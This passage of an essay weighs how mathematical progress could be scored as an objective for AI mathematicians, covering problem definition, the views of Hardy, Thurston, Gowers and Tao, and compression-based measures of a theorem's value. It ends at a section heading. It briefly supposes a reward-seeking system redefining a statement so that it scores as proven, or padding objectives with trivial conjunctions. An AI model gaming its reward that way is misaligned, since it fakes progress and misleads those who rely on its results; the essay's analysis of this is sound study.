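Nobody has to exclude the joined tetrahedra or add a special term for cavities. Mathematicians call the three counts on the right Betti numbers. This led to the question of whether Betti numbers are enough to tell shapes apart. *Analogy and invention* (Bartocci, 2017) discusses Poincaré's example showing that they are not enough in three dimensions. Poincaré also built a space that has the same homology as the three-dimensional sphere but is not a sphere. He then asked whether a stronger condition, that every loop can shrink to a point, would guarantee a sphere. This became the Poincaré conjecture, which Euler could not have stated in terms of vertices,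 edges and faces.

It is hard to know whether mathematicians were bound to end up where they did. Barkeshli and colleagues think it would be bold to claim that the course of mathematics is predetermined. They compare it to evolution, where natural laws constrain what can happen but chance events also matter. Lakatos's account covers a single case, and he simplified the history. He concedes in a footnote that a pupil's account is historically false, though he thinks it correct as a rational reconstruction.

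*Proofs and Refutations* also has critics who share much of its outlook. *lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) agrees that mathematicians can have good reasons for changing which problems and properties they treat as central. It notes that "Eulerian", a word people adopted only because some polyhedra broke the rule, turned out to describe a natural class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. Its main objection is to Lakatos's view that such changes happen through proofs and refutations. Neither of the following two cases began with a counterexample to a theorem.

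### The quintic and Hilbert's tenth problem

By the sixteenth century, mathematicians could solve equations of degree 2, 3 and 4 with formulas that use only the equation's coefficients, the four operations of arithmetic, and square roots, cube roots and so on. They then looked for a similar formula for the quintic, the general equation of degree 5. According to Rice (2025), in *Abel Answers*, Niels Henrik Abel thought he had found one, but discovered his mistake when Ferdinand Degen pressed him for an example. Abel then set out to prove that no such formula exists, and published his first proof in 1824. *The Argument of Abel on Fifth Degree Equations* states the new question as "Whether it be possible" to express a solution in this way.

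This work led to the concept of a group, and the idea is already present in the quadratic equation. Suppose x² + px + q = 0 has the solutions α and β. Then α + β = −p and αβ = q. Swapping α and β changes the sign of α − β but does not change (α − β)². *Unknown Quantity* (2006), a history of algebra, explains that any expression left unchanged by all such swaps can be written using the coefficients. Here (α − β)² = (α + β)² − 4αβ = p² − 4q. Taking a square root gives α − β, and combining this with α + β gives both solutions. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, (α − β)² = 25 − 24 = 1, so the solutions differ by 1 and add up to 5, which makes them 2 and 3.

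Solving an equation therefore depends on the ways its solutions can be rearranged. There are 2 rearrangements of two solutions, 6 of three, 24 of four and 120 of five. They form a group, which means that doing two in a row gives another rearrangement in the group, and that each can be undone. With up to four solutions, the group breaks down in stages that correspond to taking roots. The group of 120 contains a group of 60 that does not break down any further, which is why equations with five solutions have no general formula using only arithmetic and roots.

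Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that the new definitions were perhaps "more consequential than the theorem itself". Their claim that the proof required these definitions is true of the modern proof, but Abel managed without the general concept of a group. Évariste Galois introduced that concept a few years later to answer a different question, which was how to tell which quintics do have solutions of the required kind, as x⁵ = 2 does. Mathematicians later used groups to study the symmetries of crystals and geometrical figures, and asked for a classification of all the finite groups that do not break down into smaller ones.

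Hilbert's tenth problem changed direction in a similar way. In *Mathematische Probleme*, Hilbert (1900) told a congress in Paris that a good problem should be hard enough to entice people but not so hard that their efforts are hopeless. His tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but 3x + 6y = 10 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3 and 10 is not.

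Hilbert asked for a procedure, and one can recognise a procedure without a general definition of the word. Proving that none exists requires such a definition, because the proof has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others supplied what is now the standard definition of an algorithm. Turing also showed that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

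*Hilbert's problems* credits Yuri Matiyasevich with the final step in 1970, completing work by Julia Robinson, Hilary Putnam and Martin Davis. They showed how to turn any program into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops. An algorithm for Hilbert's equations would then decide which programs stop, which no algorithm can do, so no such algorithm exists. Aggarwal and colleagues find it striking that such a subtle change of perspective was so fruitful. The change was subtle only in its wording, because it depended on a whole new theory of computation, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

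Poincaré had noticed the same pattern by 1908. People kept announcing that they had solved every solvable problem, he wrote, but then the meaning of "solution" expanded and the insoluble problems became the most interesting of all. For the Greeks, a good solution used only a ruler and compass. Later mathematicians accepted formulas containing roots, and then more general functions.

### Is problem definition a separate activity?

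Somebody could object that all these definitions were just steps towards solving fixed problems. Groups came from work on the quintic, and homology came from work on Euler's formula. If good definitions always arise like this, then a system rewarded only for settling fixed statements would have to invent them along the way, and problem definition would not need its own objective function.

The quintic counts against this objection, because Abel proved in 1824 that the general quintic can't be solved in radicals, and he did it without the general concept of a group. A pass-or-fail reward would give his proof and a modern proof that uses groups the same score. Groups were valuable mostly for later problems, many of which nobody could have stated in 1824.

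A defender of the objection can reply that the system should work on thousands of problems rather than one, so that a concept that helps with many of them earns many points. Such a system might well come up with useful definitions. Groups, for example, would have helped with many questions people were already asking in number theory and geometry. But a list of problems from 1824 could not have included the classification of finite groups. If people update the list, they are still defining the problems, and the system's score depends on their choices. If the system adds to the list itself, it needs some way to tell good problems from bad ones, or it could fill the list with statements joined by "and".

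Aggarwal and colleagues quote Hilbert's remark that each age has its own problems, which the next age either solves or "casts aside as profitless". A reward for solutions covers only the first case. Mathematicians often abandon problems, although nobody can prove that a problem is profitless. In the nineteenth century, they worked hard on formulas for polyhedra with ring-shaped faces. J. C. Becker spent years on one and thought he had completed the subject, then learned that Lhuilier had known the result more than fifty years earlier. Mathematicians lost interest in the question when topology replaced the theory of polyhedra, although nobody had refuted anything.

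People therefore judge success differently in defining problems and in solving them, but the two are not separate stages of the work. A failed proof often changes the question. Abel's mistaken formula led him to look for an impossibility proof. Poincaré spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain kind of function could not exist, then, after a sleepless night, established that it did. Aggarwal and colleagues believe the same thing happens on a small scale when someone is proving a lemma, though they admit this is much harder to document.

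A pass-or-fail reward discards most of the useful information in a failed proof. Cauchy's argument is wrong as a proof about all polyhedra, so it would score 0, but the step that fails, flattening the surface, supplies the condition that makes the theorem true. A system that can identify the failed step could add this condition and try again. Aggarwal and colleagues' program, which rediscovered part of homology, adjusts its conjectures according to what it can prove. But a system that can change the statement can also earn the reward by adopting Baltzer's definition, which makes the theorem true by counting only figures that satisfy Euler's formula as polyhedra.

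## What counts as progress, and whether it reduces to one number

Mathematicians preferred the version of Euler's theorem that counts holes, though other versions were just as true. Mathematicians and philosophers have described the standard behind such choices in several ways, and a machine would maximise quite different things depending on which description it was built on.

### Hardy on serious theorems

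G. H. Hardy, in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), judged theorems by their beauty and their seriousness. A theorem is serious if it connects significant ideas, and an idea is significant if it has natural and illuminating links to many others. One example he gives of a theorem that is not serious is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). A proof checker would accept a proof of this, but the result does not lead to anything more general.

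Hardy looked for generality and depth in a significant idea. He pictured mathematical ideas as lying in layers, with the deeper ones further down. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs only the idea of divisibility, so Hardy called the theorem very important but not very deep. He thought the theorem that estimates how many primes lie below a given large number was much deeper, because mathematicians had to use the theory of functions to prove it. Depth differs from difficulty, because a superficial theorem can be very hard to prove.

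Hardy's view of what makes a theorem good would be hard to turn into a score. He thought that a good theorem needs some generality but that too much makes it insipid, so the score could not simply rise with generality. He also held that a theorem's consequences are only evidence of its seriousness. He compared Shakespeare with the playwright Thomas Otway. Shakespeare influenced the English language far more, but Hardy thought he was the better poet because he wrote better poetry. If Hardy is right, the number of times people later use a theorem is only indirect evidence of its value.

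Hardy admitted that he could not define depth precisely. The philosopher Penelope Maddy doesn't either, but she gives it a larger role. In *Defending the Axioms* (2011), she argues that there are objective facts about which concepts and axioms are deep or fruitful, and that mathematicians' choices should be judged by those facts. The concept of a group, for example, captures something important that many other possible definitions would miss, whether or not anybody likes it. In her view, mathematicians' goals are good only if they lead to deep mathematics, so a whole generation could have the wrong goals.

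If Maddy is right, Braverman's view that importance is something people assign is wrong. But there might still be no single number for a machine to get right, because one theorem could be objectively deeper than another in one respect and shallower in a different respect.

### Thurston on understanding

Thurston thought mathematicians should ask how they "advance human understanding of mathematics" instead of how they prove theorems. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the proof. In his view, people knew the theorem was true but still wanted to understand it. Hardy might have disliked the proof for a different reason, since he thought checking many separate cases was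 one of the duller forms of argument.

Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, praised his account of understanding but thought he had avoided the key issue of whether readers can rely on published proofs.

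It is unclear how to measure understanding. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed and the limit in the formal definition, and a student may grasp one without the others. *Mathematical understanding* argues that a theory of understanding should be a theory of people's abilities to reason mathematically. Abilities can at least be tested, but the tester has to decide whose abilities count and which matter most.

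A score for understanding would also reward work that a score for new theorems would not, such as rediscovering a known result. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2026) writes that he has never tried to prove famous conjectures, and that he is happy even when he rediscovers something, because "the world is making more sense" either way.

### Gowers on problems and theories

Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), distinguishes theory-builders, who think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, from problem-solvers, who think the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both views but do not give them equal weight. Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, said he had never started off with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics". Erdős, a problem-solver, left an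 enormous number of problems but comparatively little theory.

The two groups also mean different things by depth. To a theory-builder, a theorem is deep if its proof uses another significant theorem, whose proof uses another, and so on. A problem-solver may call a theorem deep if it has a short proof from first principles that nobody could have found without a general idea learned from earlier work. A program could trace the chain of theorems through a library such as Mathlib, but it could not trace the influence of a general idea in the same way, because a formal proof does not have to cite the idea that inspired it.

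Gowers gives an example from Ramsey theory. Among any six people, there are always three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. R(k) is the smallest number of people that guarantees such a group of k instead of three. Erdős showed that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2) by tossing an imaginary coin for each pair of people to decide whether they know each other. With k = 10 and 32 people, the average number of such groups is about four in a million. Since the average is below 1, some outcome must contain no such group, so 32 people are not enough to guarantee one. According to Gowers, this result is famous because people learned from it to use random choices in other problems. It was not difficult, had few direct applications and did not settle an old question.

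A simple argument shows that the Ramsey number R(k) is at most 4^k. Gowers spent many months trying to replace the 4 with something smaller. He considered this one of the major problems in combinatorics because he thought a solution would almost certainly need a major new technique. He was almost embarrassed to write this, knowing that many mathematicians would think of the problem as "more of a puzzle". In 2023 four mathematicians lowered the 4 slightly, using a new method that others have since adapted to related problems.

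Michael Harris, who criticised the comparison with Go, also doubts this division. He says in his book *Mathematics without Apologies*, quoted in *Problem solvers and theory builders*, that even Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands, two of the most ambitious theory-builders, aimed everything they built at specific old problems. If so, solving problems and building theories are harder to separate than the labels suggest. A hiring committee may still have to choose between someone who solved a problem and someone who built a theory.

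### Tao's list and Kasirzadeh's two models

Tao, in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), lists 21 qualities that good mathematics may have, including rigour, beauty, usefulness, taste and clear exposition, and ends the list with "etc., etc." He writes that mathematical quality "lacks an obvious canonical total ordering", so no single ranking of all mathematics stands out as the right one. He also warns that a field can suffer if it pursues one or two qualities at the expense of the rest, for example by filling up with astounding conjectures that nobody can hope to prove, or with ever more elegant proofs of classical results.

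Even so, Tao tentatively conjectures that there is a universal notion of good mathematics, because work that is good in one sense tends to lead to work that is good in others. He illustrates this with Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed share of the whole numbers, such as 1%, contains evenly spaced sequences (like 5, 11, 17, 23) of any length. After Endre Szemerédi proved this in the 1970s, other mathematicians found three very different proofs. None of the four methods alone worked for the primes, which are too thinly spread, but Ben Green and Tao combined ideas from several of them to prove that the primes also contain evenly spaced sequences of any length. This example shows that the pattern exists, but Tao chose it and took part in it, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

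In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematicians progress mainly by proving the items on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and its direction is for now a matter of negotiation involving human purposes, desires and experience.

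The checklist model's objective function is the number of problems solved. By the end of October 2026, according to Kasirzadeh, AI systems had solved two of the Clay Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven published in 2000. The Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed three weeks later. Once a system has solved every problem on the list, this function gives it no reason to do anything else.

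Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that once the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians could give public grounds for accepting the theorem. They count this as knowledge, as distinct from understanding, which is a grasp of how the ideas fit together. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, imagines separating the two permanently, with a machine measuring mathematical progress and publications mainly helping people understand it. For Thurston, progress consists in what people come to understand, so he would not have called what the machine measured progress.

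### Thurston and the theory of foliations

These accounts disagree about Thurston's own early career. As a graduate student, he began working on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He soon proved several dramatic theorems, including one that gives the exact condition for a space to have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising others not to enter it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

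He did not think the subject was exhausted, since many interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which assumed a background few readers had, and the little chance he had left others to earn credit for theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

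Thurston's work on foliations was a triumph on the checklist model, because it settled major questions in the field. Hardy would have had no reason to think less of the theorems when mathematicians left the field, because he did not judge a theorem's seriousness by its consequences. Tao's view implies that the theorems would have been better mathematics if they had led to more work. The record is mixed by Thurston's own standard, because he thought that few mathematicians in the 1990s still understood the subject as well as people had when he was working on it. We have only his explanation of why people left, and the field might have shrunk anyway. But these standards would lead to different judgments of his theorems even if everyone agreed about what happened.

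### When a ranking has a function

A mathematician who values several things can still have a single objective function. Suppose the mathematician compares the results on a finite list. The comparisons are complete if, for any two results, the mathematician judges at least one to be at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever X is judged at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, X is also judged at least as good as Z. If both conditions hold, a function can assign a higher number to the better of any two results and the same number to equally good results.

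We can construct the function by counting, for each result, how many results on the list it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity every result counted for Y is also counted for X, so X's count is at least as high. If X is strictly better, its count is higher, because X is counted for itself but not for Y. By completeness, any two results are either tied or one is better, so the function reproduces the whole ranking.

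This also works for an infinite list whose entries can be numbered first, second, third and so on, as all possible Lean statements can. Instead of each result adding 1 to the total, the first on the list adds 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the total stays finite.

A mathematician could therefore take all 21 of Tao's qualities into account and still have a single function, provided the final judgements were complete and transitive. But constructing the function this way requires the whole ranking in advance, so it does not help anyone who wants to use the function to find the ranking. The numbers also represent only an order. If three results rank worst, middle and best, then 1, 2, 3 represents the ranking as well as 1, 2, 1,000 does. A reinforcement learning system maximises average reward, so the choice between these sets of numbers can change its behaviour. With rewards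 of 1, 2 and 3, an even gamble between the worst and best results has the same average reward as getting the middle result for certain. With rewards of 1, 2 and 1,000, the gamble's average reward is about 250 times as high as the middle result's.

### Weighing depth against usefulness

The simplest way to combine two values is to give each a weight and add. Suppose that three results have these invented scores for depth and usefulness: A has (9, 2), B has (4, 8) and C has (6, 5). If depth has weight w, between 0 and 1, and usefulness has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

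- A: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w
- B: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w
- C: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

A ranks above B when 2 + 7w > 8 − 4w, or w > 6/11 (about 0.545). Near this point, a small change in the weights can reverse the ranking.

| Weight on depth | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 5.2 | B, C, A |
| 0.55 | 5.85 | 5.8 | 5.55 | A, B, C |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 5.8 | A, C, B |

C never comes first. It beats A only if w is less than 1/2 and beats B only if w is more than 3/5, which can't both be true. Yet neither A nor B beats C on both counts, since C is more useful than A and deeper than B. C still loses because the average of A and B, (6.5, 5), is deeper than C and just as useful, so at least one of them has a higher total than C whatever the weights.

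Someone who values balance might reasonably prefer C. If each result's score is the lower of its two numbers, A gets 2, B gets 4 and C gets 5, so C wins. This is also a single function, but no weighted sum would rank C first. A laboratory that considers only weighted sums therefore rules out some reasonable preferences, whatever weights it chooses.

Which result comes first also depends on the spacing of the scores. If C's depth is 8 instead of 6, the order of the three results by depth is unchanged, but C now comes first for every w between 3/7 and 3/4. Hardy said that some theorems are much deeper than others, but he had no unit of depth for deciding whether C deserves a 6 or an 8.

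### Disagreement between people

Hardy claimed that no other subject had such "unanimously accepted standards". Tao sees no universal agreement about how to weight the qualities he lists, and his list conflicts with Hardy's opinions. It includes exposition, which Hardy called work for second-rate minds, and applications, although Hardy thought the useful parts of mathematics were mostly dull. Mathematicians clearly differ on these general standards, but how often they agree about particular results is a question for experiments.

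A defender of a single function can reply that it should combine everyone's judgements, for example by majority vote. Suppose one mathematician ranks three results by depth (A, C, B), another by usefulness (B, C, A) and a third by balance (C, B, A). C beats both A and B by two votes to one, so it wins the vote even though it would not come first under any weighted sum.

Majority voting does not always produce a ranking, though. If the three rankings were A, C, B; then C, B, A; and then B, A, C, a majority would prefer A to C, C to B, and B to A. No function can represent this cycle, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that unanimous preferences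 prevail, no one person's preferences always decide the group's, and the group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.

A rule can avoid Arrow's result by averaging numerical scores instead of using rankings, but then a 9 from one mathematician has to mean the same as a 9 from another. People may also disagree about which rule to use. Still, once they have chosen such a rule, they have a single function, so disagreement between people does not show that no single function could serve as the objective of mathematics.

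### Values that cannot be compared

A single mathematician may also be unable to say whether A or B is better. Philosophers have a test for whether this means they are equally good. If they are, a slightly deeper version of A, with scores of (9.1, 2), must be better than B. If the mathematician still cannot choose between that version and B, then A and B were not equal. The mathematician's ranking is then incomplete, and no single function can represent it, because given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger.

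A family of functions can represent an incomplete ranking of results. X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the family gives X at least as high a number as Y. If some functions rate X higher and others rate Y higher, the family does not rank the two. On a finite list, any transitive set of comparisons has such a family, however many gaps it has, provided each result counts as at least as good as itself. One such family has a function for each result Z on the list, which gives 1 to everything at least as good as Z and 0 to everything else. If X is at least as good as Y, transitivity guarantees that no function gives X a lower number than Y. If X is not at least as good as Y, the function for Y gives Y a 1 and X a 0.

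In the example, depth and usefulness can form the family, and they do not rank any of A, B and C above another. A fourth result, D, with scores of (5, 4), ranks below C, which is both deeper and more useful. But D is more useful than A and less deep, and it is deeper than B and less useful, so the family does not rank it against either.

The reply here is that a system can maximise one function that agrees with the family wherever the family gives a ranking. Adding the two scores gives 11 for A, 12 for B, 11 for C and 9 for D. A system that maximises this sum will never choose D when C is available, but it will choose B over A, although nobody judged B to be better. The reply therefore works if the system only has to avoid choices that mathematicians would reject, but not if the function has to represent their values.

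This may not matter for a single choice, because neither A nor B would be a mistake. It matters more for a system that makes thousands of choices and always prefers results like B, because it could produce the kind of one-sided field that Tao warns about. A richer function can address this by scoring a whole body of work. If scores can be added, ten results like C have a total depth of 60 and a total usefulness of 50, while four like A and six like B have totals of 60 and 56. The mixture is better, even for someone who would choose C if only one result were available. But mathematicians may be no more able to compare a deep body of work with a useful one than they are to compare single results.

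If Tao's conjecture is right and every kind of good mathematics eventually leads to the other kinds, a function could instead score a result by everything that follows from it. But Tao says it is hard to predict without hindsight which work will have this effect, so a system would have to wait decades for its reward or be trained on somebody's guess about what will follow.

### Values that change over time

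According to Tao, what counts as good mathematics should depend on the state of the field. A new field may need conjectures and experiments, while a mature one may need a general theory to organise its results. A single function can account for this by taking the state of the field as an input. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a rule of this kind for judging human work, which would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. An identical paper would therefore earn less credit as the tools improved.

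Changes in the standards themselves are harder to capture in one number. Hadari and Koberda summarise the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account, in which a mathematical practice consists of a language, a set of accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions people consider important, and general commitments, including the goals of mathematics. Kitcher thinks progress can transform all five. Thurston likewise suggests that mathematics includes whatever mathematicians study, and that its subject matter changes as their thinking becomes more sophisticated.

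The function could take these standards as an input too and score each result by the standards of its time, but this works only for the past. A long enough table could list every past period's judgements, but it would have no entries for future ones. For those, the function would amount to an instruction to ask mathematicians later, which a system cannot follow today. It also would not have settled whether J. C. Becker should spend years on polyhedra with ring-shaped faces, since that depends on whether he should have cared about the standards of his own time or those of the next generation. If a system produces much of what mathematicians read, it may also influence the standards by which they later judge it.

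Maddy's view provides a better reply. If depth is objective, changes in what mathematicians value may be like changes in scientists' estimates of the age of the Earth, which varied greatly even though there was a right answer all along. A fixed function could then describe depth even as opinions about it changed. But a single function would work only if depth ranked every pair of results and changes in taste were corrections rather than fashions. The move from counting ring-shaped faces to counting holes looks like a correction, because holes belong to the shape itself. It is harder to call the preference for theory-builders over problem-solvers that Gowers observed in 2000 a correction, and he described it as a matter of what was fashionable at the moment.

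## Formulas proposed for the value of a theorem or definition

Several researchers have proposed formulas that calculate the value of a theorem or definition using only statements, definitions and proofs, so they don't need mathematicians' rankings. Most of these formulas measure compression, which is how much length definitions and theorems save across many statements and proofs. Poincaré had already judged results by how much thought they save, but he gave no way to calculate the saving.

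### Short lists of theorems with many consequences

Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, ask what an AI system could maximise to discover mathematics. They propose that a good body of theorems is short but lies only a few steps of deduction from many provable statements. By this standard, a new theorem is valuable if it is short and brings many more statements within, say, five steps. They do not specify how many more statements would justify a given increase in length.

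The idea comes from the way scientists judge theories. A good theory is short and accounts for many observations, and Bengio and Whitammer replaced observations with provable statements. They wanted an objective that doesn't need people to label theorems as interesting, although they would still start a system on theorems that people like, to save time. Some simple tricks fail under this objective. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" produces one theorem about as long as the hundred together, so the list gets no shorter. Adding an ugly restatement of a known theorem makes the list longer without making any more statements easy to prove.

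The objective rewards the wrong theorems if every provable statement counts equally, because most provable statements are junk. For example, the theorem that A, B, C and D together imply "A and B and C and D" would score extremely well, because it is very short and saves steps in proving an unlimited number of statements joined by "and". A designer could prevent this by giving more weight to statements worth reaching, but somebody would have to decide which ones those are. Bengio and Whitammer also suggest testing how well a system that has studied a list of theorems can guess whether other statements are provable, perhaps using a part of Mathlib that it has not seen. The weights would then come from the people who decided what to put in Mathlib.

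Bengio and Whitammer admit that their objective takes too much computation to evaluate directly. They suggest, as a rough substitute, measuring how, and how often, people use a theorem. They also suggest that useful theorems may be surprising ones. A system that assigns probability p to a statement can expect to gain −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information by settling it. The gain is greatest, at 1 bit, when p is one half. Somebody who was 99% sure of the Riemann hypothesis would expect to gain only 0.08 bits from settling it. Anyone who has not calculated the trillionth binary digit of π would gain a full bit from learning it, and another from learning the next digit.

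### The saving from a definition

The value of a definition is easier to calculate if we consider only proofs that people have already written. Let P be a collection of proofs and A a proposed definition. The abstraction utility of A is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A).

In the simplest version, a definition's utility is the number of symbols it saves. Suppose ten 20-symbol proofs share a 12-symbol passage. A definition that gives the passage a one-symbol name takes 13 symbols and shortens each proof to 9, so its utility is 200 − 13 − 90 = 97. If only one proof contains the passage, the utility is 20 − 13 − 9 = −2, so the definition is not worth making.

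With n such proofs, the utility is 11n − 13, which is positive when n is at least 2. The definition is the same in every case, so its value depends on what people have already written. This is a problem when judging a new concept. In 1824, for example, the formula would have missed most of the value of groups, which mainly helped with later problems.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) used this formula to find useful definitions in collections of computer programs. Its search starts with a blank pattern and fills in one gap at a time. It drops a partial pattern if nothing in the collection matches it, or if every way of completing it would save less than the best definition found so far. Barkeshli and colleagues are interested in using the same formula to measure the importance of theorems. They estimate that the search time grows exponentially with the size of the definition,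 so a program would have to build large concepts in layers from smaller ones.

The formula fails when the shared passage has no mathematical interest. If a hundred proofs begin with "Let n be a whole number greater than 1", an abbreviation for those words could save more symbols than a new concept that appears in only three proofs.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much repetition real proofs contain. It replaces every lemma in a Lean proof with the lemma's own proof, looks for repeated passages in the result, and compares the possible saving with the saving the author's lemmas achieved. Lemmas in Mathlib achieved 73% of the possible saving, and those in human research code achieved 61%. AI-written proofs could be compressed two to four times as much as Mathlib's. This doesn't make them better mathematics, since a proof can be highly compressible simply because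 its author kept repeating the same steps. The measure also misses the most typical use of a lemma, proving something general once and applying it to several different cases.

### Human mathematics as the compressible part

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that the mathematics people discover and value differs from the rest of formal mathematics because layers of definitions can compress it enormously. Their main example is the way we write numbers. Writing 999 with only 1s takes 999 of them. With extra symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 27 symbols, nine of each kind. Adding a symbol for a thousand extends the range to 9,999 and requires at most nine more symbols. A few well-chosen definitions therefore extend the range exponentially.

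This works because the order of the 1s does not matter. Definitions help much less with strings of letters, where order matters. There are about a million strings of 20 letters that use only a and b. Adding eight abbreviations, whatever they stand for, gives ten symbols. These can form only about 111,000 strings of five symbols or fewer, so at least 89% of the 20-letter strings still need more than five symbols. Aksenov and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They suggest that human mathematics behaves like the numbers, while formal mathematics as a whole behaves more like the strings.

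They tested this on Mathlib. For each entry, they counted the tokens (words and symbols) in the Lean code as written, then calculated its length with every definition and lemma replaced by its contents, all the way down. The median written length is roughly 50 to 120 tokens, whether entries depend on a few layers of definitions or on 300. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest expansion, of an entry from algebraic geometry, is about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

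Worthless statements can show the same pattern. Let C₁ be "2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4", let C₂ be "C₁ and C₁", let C₃ be "C₂ and C₂", and so on. The written length stays at three tokens after the first step, while the expanded length doubles with each layer. C₃₄₆ contains more than 10¹⁰⁴ copies of 2 + 2 = 4. The Mathlib data are good evidence that human mathematics is unlike a random string, but they do not distinguish it from well-organised but worthless statements.

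Aksenov and colleagues had no comparable library of the mathematics that people ignore, so their case that most of it resists compression is theoretical. Some long random formulas that join letters with "and", "or" and "not" are false whichever letters are true. Computer scientists believe that the shortest proof that such a formula is always false is usually exponentially long, because it has to cover essentially every combination of true and false letters. Aksenov and colleagues argue that definitions could not shorten these proofs radically unless P = NP, which most experts doubt but nobody has disproved.

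Aksenov and colleagues also propose a score for individual entries, T₀, which is the expanded length divided by the written length. A high T₀ means that definitions save a lot of space, but even a trivial theorem can have one. Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal takes 8 tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. It scores so highly only because its number system has a complicated definition. They recommend T₀ as just one part of what guides an AI system, since it could push the system towards abstraction for its own sake.

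### Long proofs of short statements

Another of their scores, I₀, is the written length of a proof divided by the written length of the statement. If a 10-token statement has a 500-token proof, its I₀ is 50. The score is motivated by landmark results such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which are short to state and very long to prove. Such a theorem also saves people a lot of work, because they can cite it in a line instead of repeating the proof.

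Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, gives counterexamples in both directions. Some routine calculations have short statements but long proofs, whereas Euclid needed only a few lines to show that there are infinitely many primes. Hardy's fact about 8712 and 9801 resembles the routine calculations. Hardy thought it was not serious, but a proof that checked all 9,000 four-digit numbers would give it a far higher ratio than Euclid's theorem. In Lean, a single command can sometimes do this kind of check, and because I₀ counts tokens, the proof would then be very short. The score therefore also depends on which commands Lean has.

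An author can change I₀ without changing the mathematics. If the author moves most of the 500-token proof into separate lemmas and leaves 20 tokens that cite them, I₀ drops from 50 to 2. Counting the lemmas too would prevent this, but then the score would depend on how concise the author was. If proof length were measured in lines of code, the Riemann hypothesis would have lost more than 99% of its score when Sernau's group posted its shorter version of the proof.

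Barkeshli and colleagues avoid both problems by using the shortest proof that exists, whether or not anybody has found it. They define the efficiency of a statement P as

E(P) = m(P) / l(P),

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the smallest total length of the statements in any proof of P. No program can compute m(P) for every P. If somebody already has a proof, a program could in principle try every shorter one, though there would usually be far too many. If nobody has a proof, the search might never end, because there may be none to find. Barkeshli and colleagues note that the minimum becomes computable if a program considers only a finite part of mathematics, but the answer can then change as that part grows.

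They also consider measuring a text by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Programs can compress some texts more than definitions can. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π, but nobody knows of repeated passages in those digits that definitions could abbreviate to shorten the text. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text.

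Aksenov and colleagues give a counterexample to their own I₀, for which they thank the logician Sam Buss. It is the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that if the system is consistent and rich enough, any proof of this theorem within it has length at least proportional to √k, whatever definitions people add. If k is 10¹², the statement fits on one line but its proof needs something like a million symbols.

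Aksenov and colleagues make the ratio far larger by taking k from the busy beaver function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any program of size n takes before stopping, ignoring programs that never stop. It eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, but "BB(100)" takes only a few symbols to write. This gives an endless family of theorems, one for each n, with enormous values of I₀. They think few people would find these theorems very interesting individually. Using the shortest proof does not avoid the problem, because Pudlák's result applies to every proof.

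Requiring theorems to be new would not fix the ratio either. Gangloff observes that a reformulation can be very valuable because it shortens many proofs, even though it adds no new fact. A dull generalisation would count as new, although its proof is a routine adaptation of an old one.

### Hubs and bottlenecks

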